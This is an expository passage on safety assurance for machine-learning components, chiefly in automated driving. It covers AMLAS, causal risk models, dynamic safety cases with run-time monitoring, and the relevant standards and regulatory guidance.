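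Safety engineers have long argued that a system can be unsafe even when each part works as specified, because the parts can combine to cause an accident. Most research on OOD data examines only individual components. Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a model's accuracy as a measure of safety. They also cite Ramakrishna's observation that the general patterns used in safety cases do not capture how the assurance of a learned component affects the assurance of the whole system.

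AMLAS's developers accept the objection. AMLAS covers only one component and assumes that someone has already correctly identified the hazards and allocated the requirements. Paterson and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with guidance for the whole system, such as York's SACE.

A reported case from medicine shows why the assumption about hazards matters. Engineers applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, they discovered a hazard that the original analysis had missed, in which the system correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on the accompanying map. The system would have passed a test of the classification alone. The discovery led the engineers to revise the hazard analysis.

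Engineers can use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, to follow an error through the system. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) connect such a network to SafeML, which measures the statistical difference between training data and current data. They demonstrate the combination on a simulated platoon of vehicles that recognise traffic signs. When the data shift, the estimated chance of a recognition failure rises, and so does the estimated risk for the platoon.

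To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of the car's forecasts from clean tracks are harmful, and 25% of those from flawed tracks are too. If 4% of tracks are normally flawed, the overall rate of harmful forecasts is 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 25%, or 2.9%. If a monitor's reading implies that 30% are flawed, the rate rises to 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 25%, or 8.9%. The planner can slow down in response to the higher rate, whereas an alarm on the images alone would not measure how much worse the forecasts had become.

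Engineers also want to know what would happen if they changed a component, so the network has to represent causes, not just correlations. For example, if darkness both worsens tracks and makes pedestrians harder to predict, some of the correlation between poor tracks and poor predictions comes from the darkness. Gansch and colleagues (2025) use causal reasoning to analyze the safety of an automated-driving perception system.

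| | Day, 80% of tracks | Night, 20% of tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tracks | 2% | 20% |
| Harmful forecasts from clean tracks | 1% | 10% |
| Harmful forecasts from flawed tracks | 5% | 14% |

Over all driving, 3.0% of forecasts are harmful, with rates of 11.4% for flawed tracks and 2.5% for clean ones. A perfect tracker would reduce the overall rate only to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, because 10% of forecasts at night would still be harmful. Taking 2.5% as the rate with a perfect tracker more than doubles the apparent benefit of improving the tracker, and it could lead the manufacturer to neglect the predictor's weakness at night.

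*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a formal version of this approach. It describes the surroundings and the system's internal state in one causal model, from which engineers can derive hazards and requirements. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, argue more broadly that conventional safety assurance needs several extensions, and that a combination of these may partly close the gap.

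That caution is justified, because somebody has to draw the diagram, and if it omits darkness, the calculated answer will be wrong but look just as precise. For new kinds of situation, there may also be no data for estimating the probabilities. Causal analysis and AMLAS are best used together, since the causal model needs failure rates for each component and AMLAS needs a hazard analysis of the whole car.

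### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case written before release is partly a prediction about how the car will be used and what it will encounter. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* introduced the idea of updating the safety case with data from operation, using an example from aviation. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* describes how engineers can choose what to monitor. Before release, they look for ways each claim in their safety case could turn out to be false and specify monitors that would detect this.

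For the contract above, the method might start from the claim that the tracker swaps identities in at most 1 track in 200 on ordinary streets. A change in clothing fashions or a new kind of scooter could make this false. The car can't count its own swaps reliably, so the manufacturer has people review a random sample of 2,000 tracks a week. At the guaranteed rate, they would find about ten swaps. If the manufacturer reopens the argument whenever the reviewers find 20 or more in a week, chance alone will make it do so about one week in 290. If the rate rises to twice the guaranteed one, the reviewers have about a 53% chance of finding at least 20 each week, so they will probably notice within two or three weeks.

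Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring from offline monitoring. Online monitoring compares the model with its requirements while the machine runs, and can trigger a switch to another component. They cite Denney and Pai, who derive the indicators to monitor, and the actions to take when one fails, for uncrewed aircraft that taxi with the help of a neural network. Offline monitoring checks for changes that make the requirements unsuitable, such as the new hazard in the prostate system.

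These indicators show which claim has failed but not how much more dangerous the car has become. Twice as many swapped identities might matter little on quiet roads but a great deal outside a school. Engineers need the system-level model to estimate the added danger and decide whether to stop the fleet, restrict its routes or wait for the next update. Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy, agreed before release, that covers how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its effects and correct the problem.

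Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, report that dynamic safety cases have rarely been applied, and use robots that work alongside people as a test case. The evidence for AMLAS is also limited. Researchers have applied it to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, an emergency brake for pedestrians and a wildfire alarm, which suggests that engineers can carry it out, but these studies don't measure whether products developed with it have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds.

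### Standards and regulation

ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in road vehicles, predates the widespread use of learned models. Paterson and colleagues cite an analysis by Salay and others, who recommended adapting the standard to cover how engineers develop such models. Two newer documents partly fill this gap. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, and AMLAS has informed the work on it. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

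UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop*, a talk about a commercial tool, describes the standard's safety performance indicators as metrics for assessing the system's safety performance. The tool links each indicator to a claim in the safety case and updates the claim's status as new data arrive. The weekly count of swapped identities could be one such indicator for an interface. These standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

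Aviation guidance comes closer to treating models separately. In its non-binding concept paper of March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define operating conditions for the part of the system that contains the learned model, and to trace them to the conditions for the whole system. For the car, this would mean specifying limits on the tracks the predictor receives and showing which roads and weather could produce tracks outside those limits.

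In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a predetermined change control plan for a medical device, which lets the manufacturer make specified changes to a learned model without a new application for each one. Under the agency's guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely effects, including how one change affects another. A comparable plan for a car could let the manufacturer retrain the detector and the predictor within stated limits, provided that it tests each new detector with the predictor that will receive its tracks.
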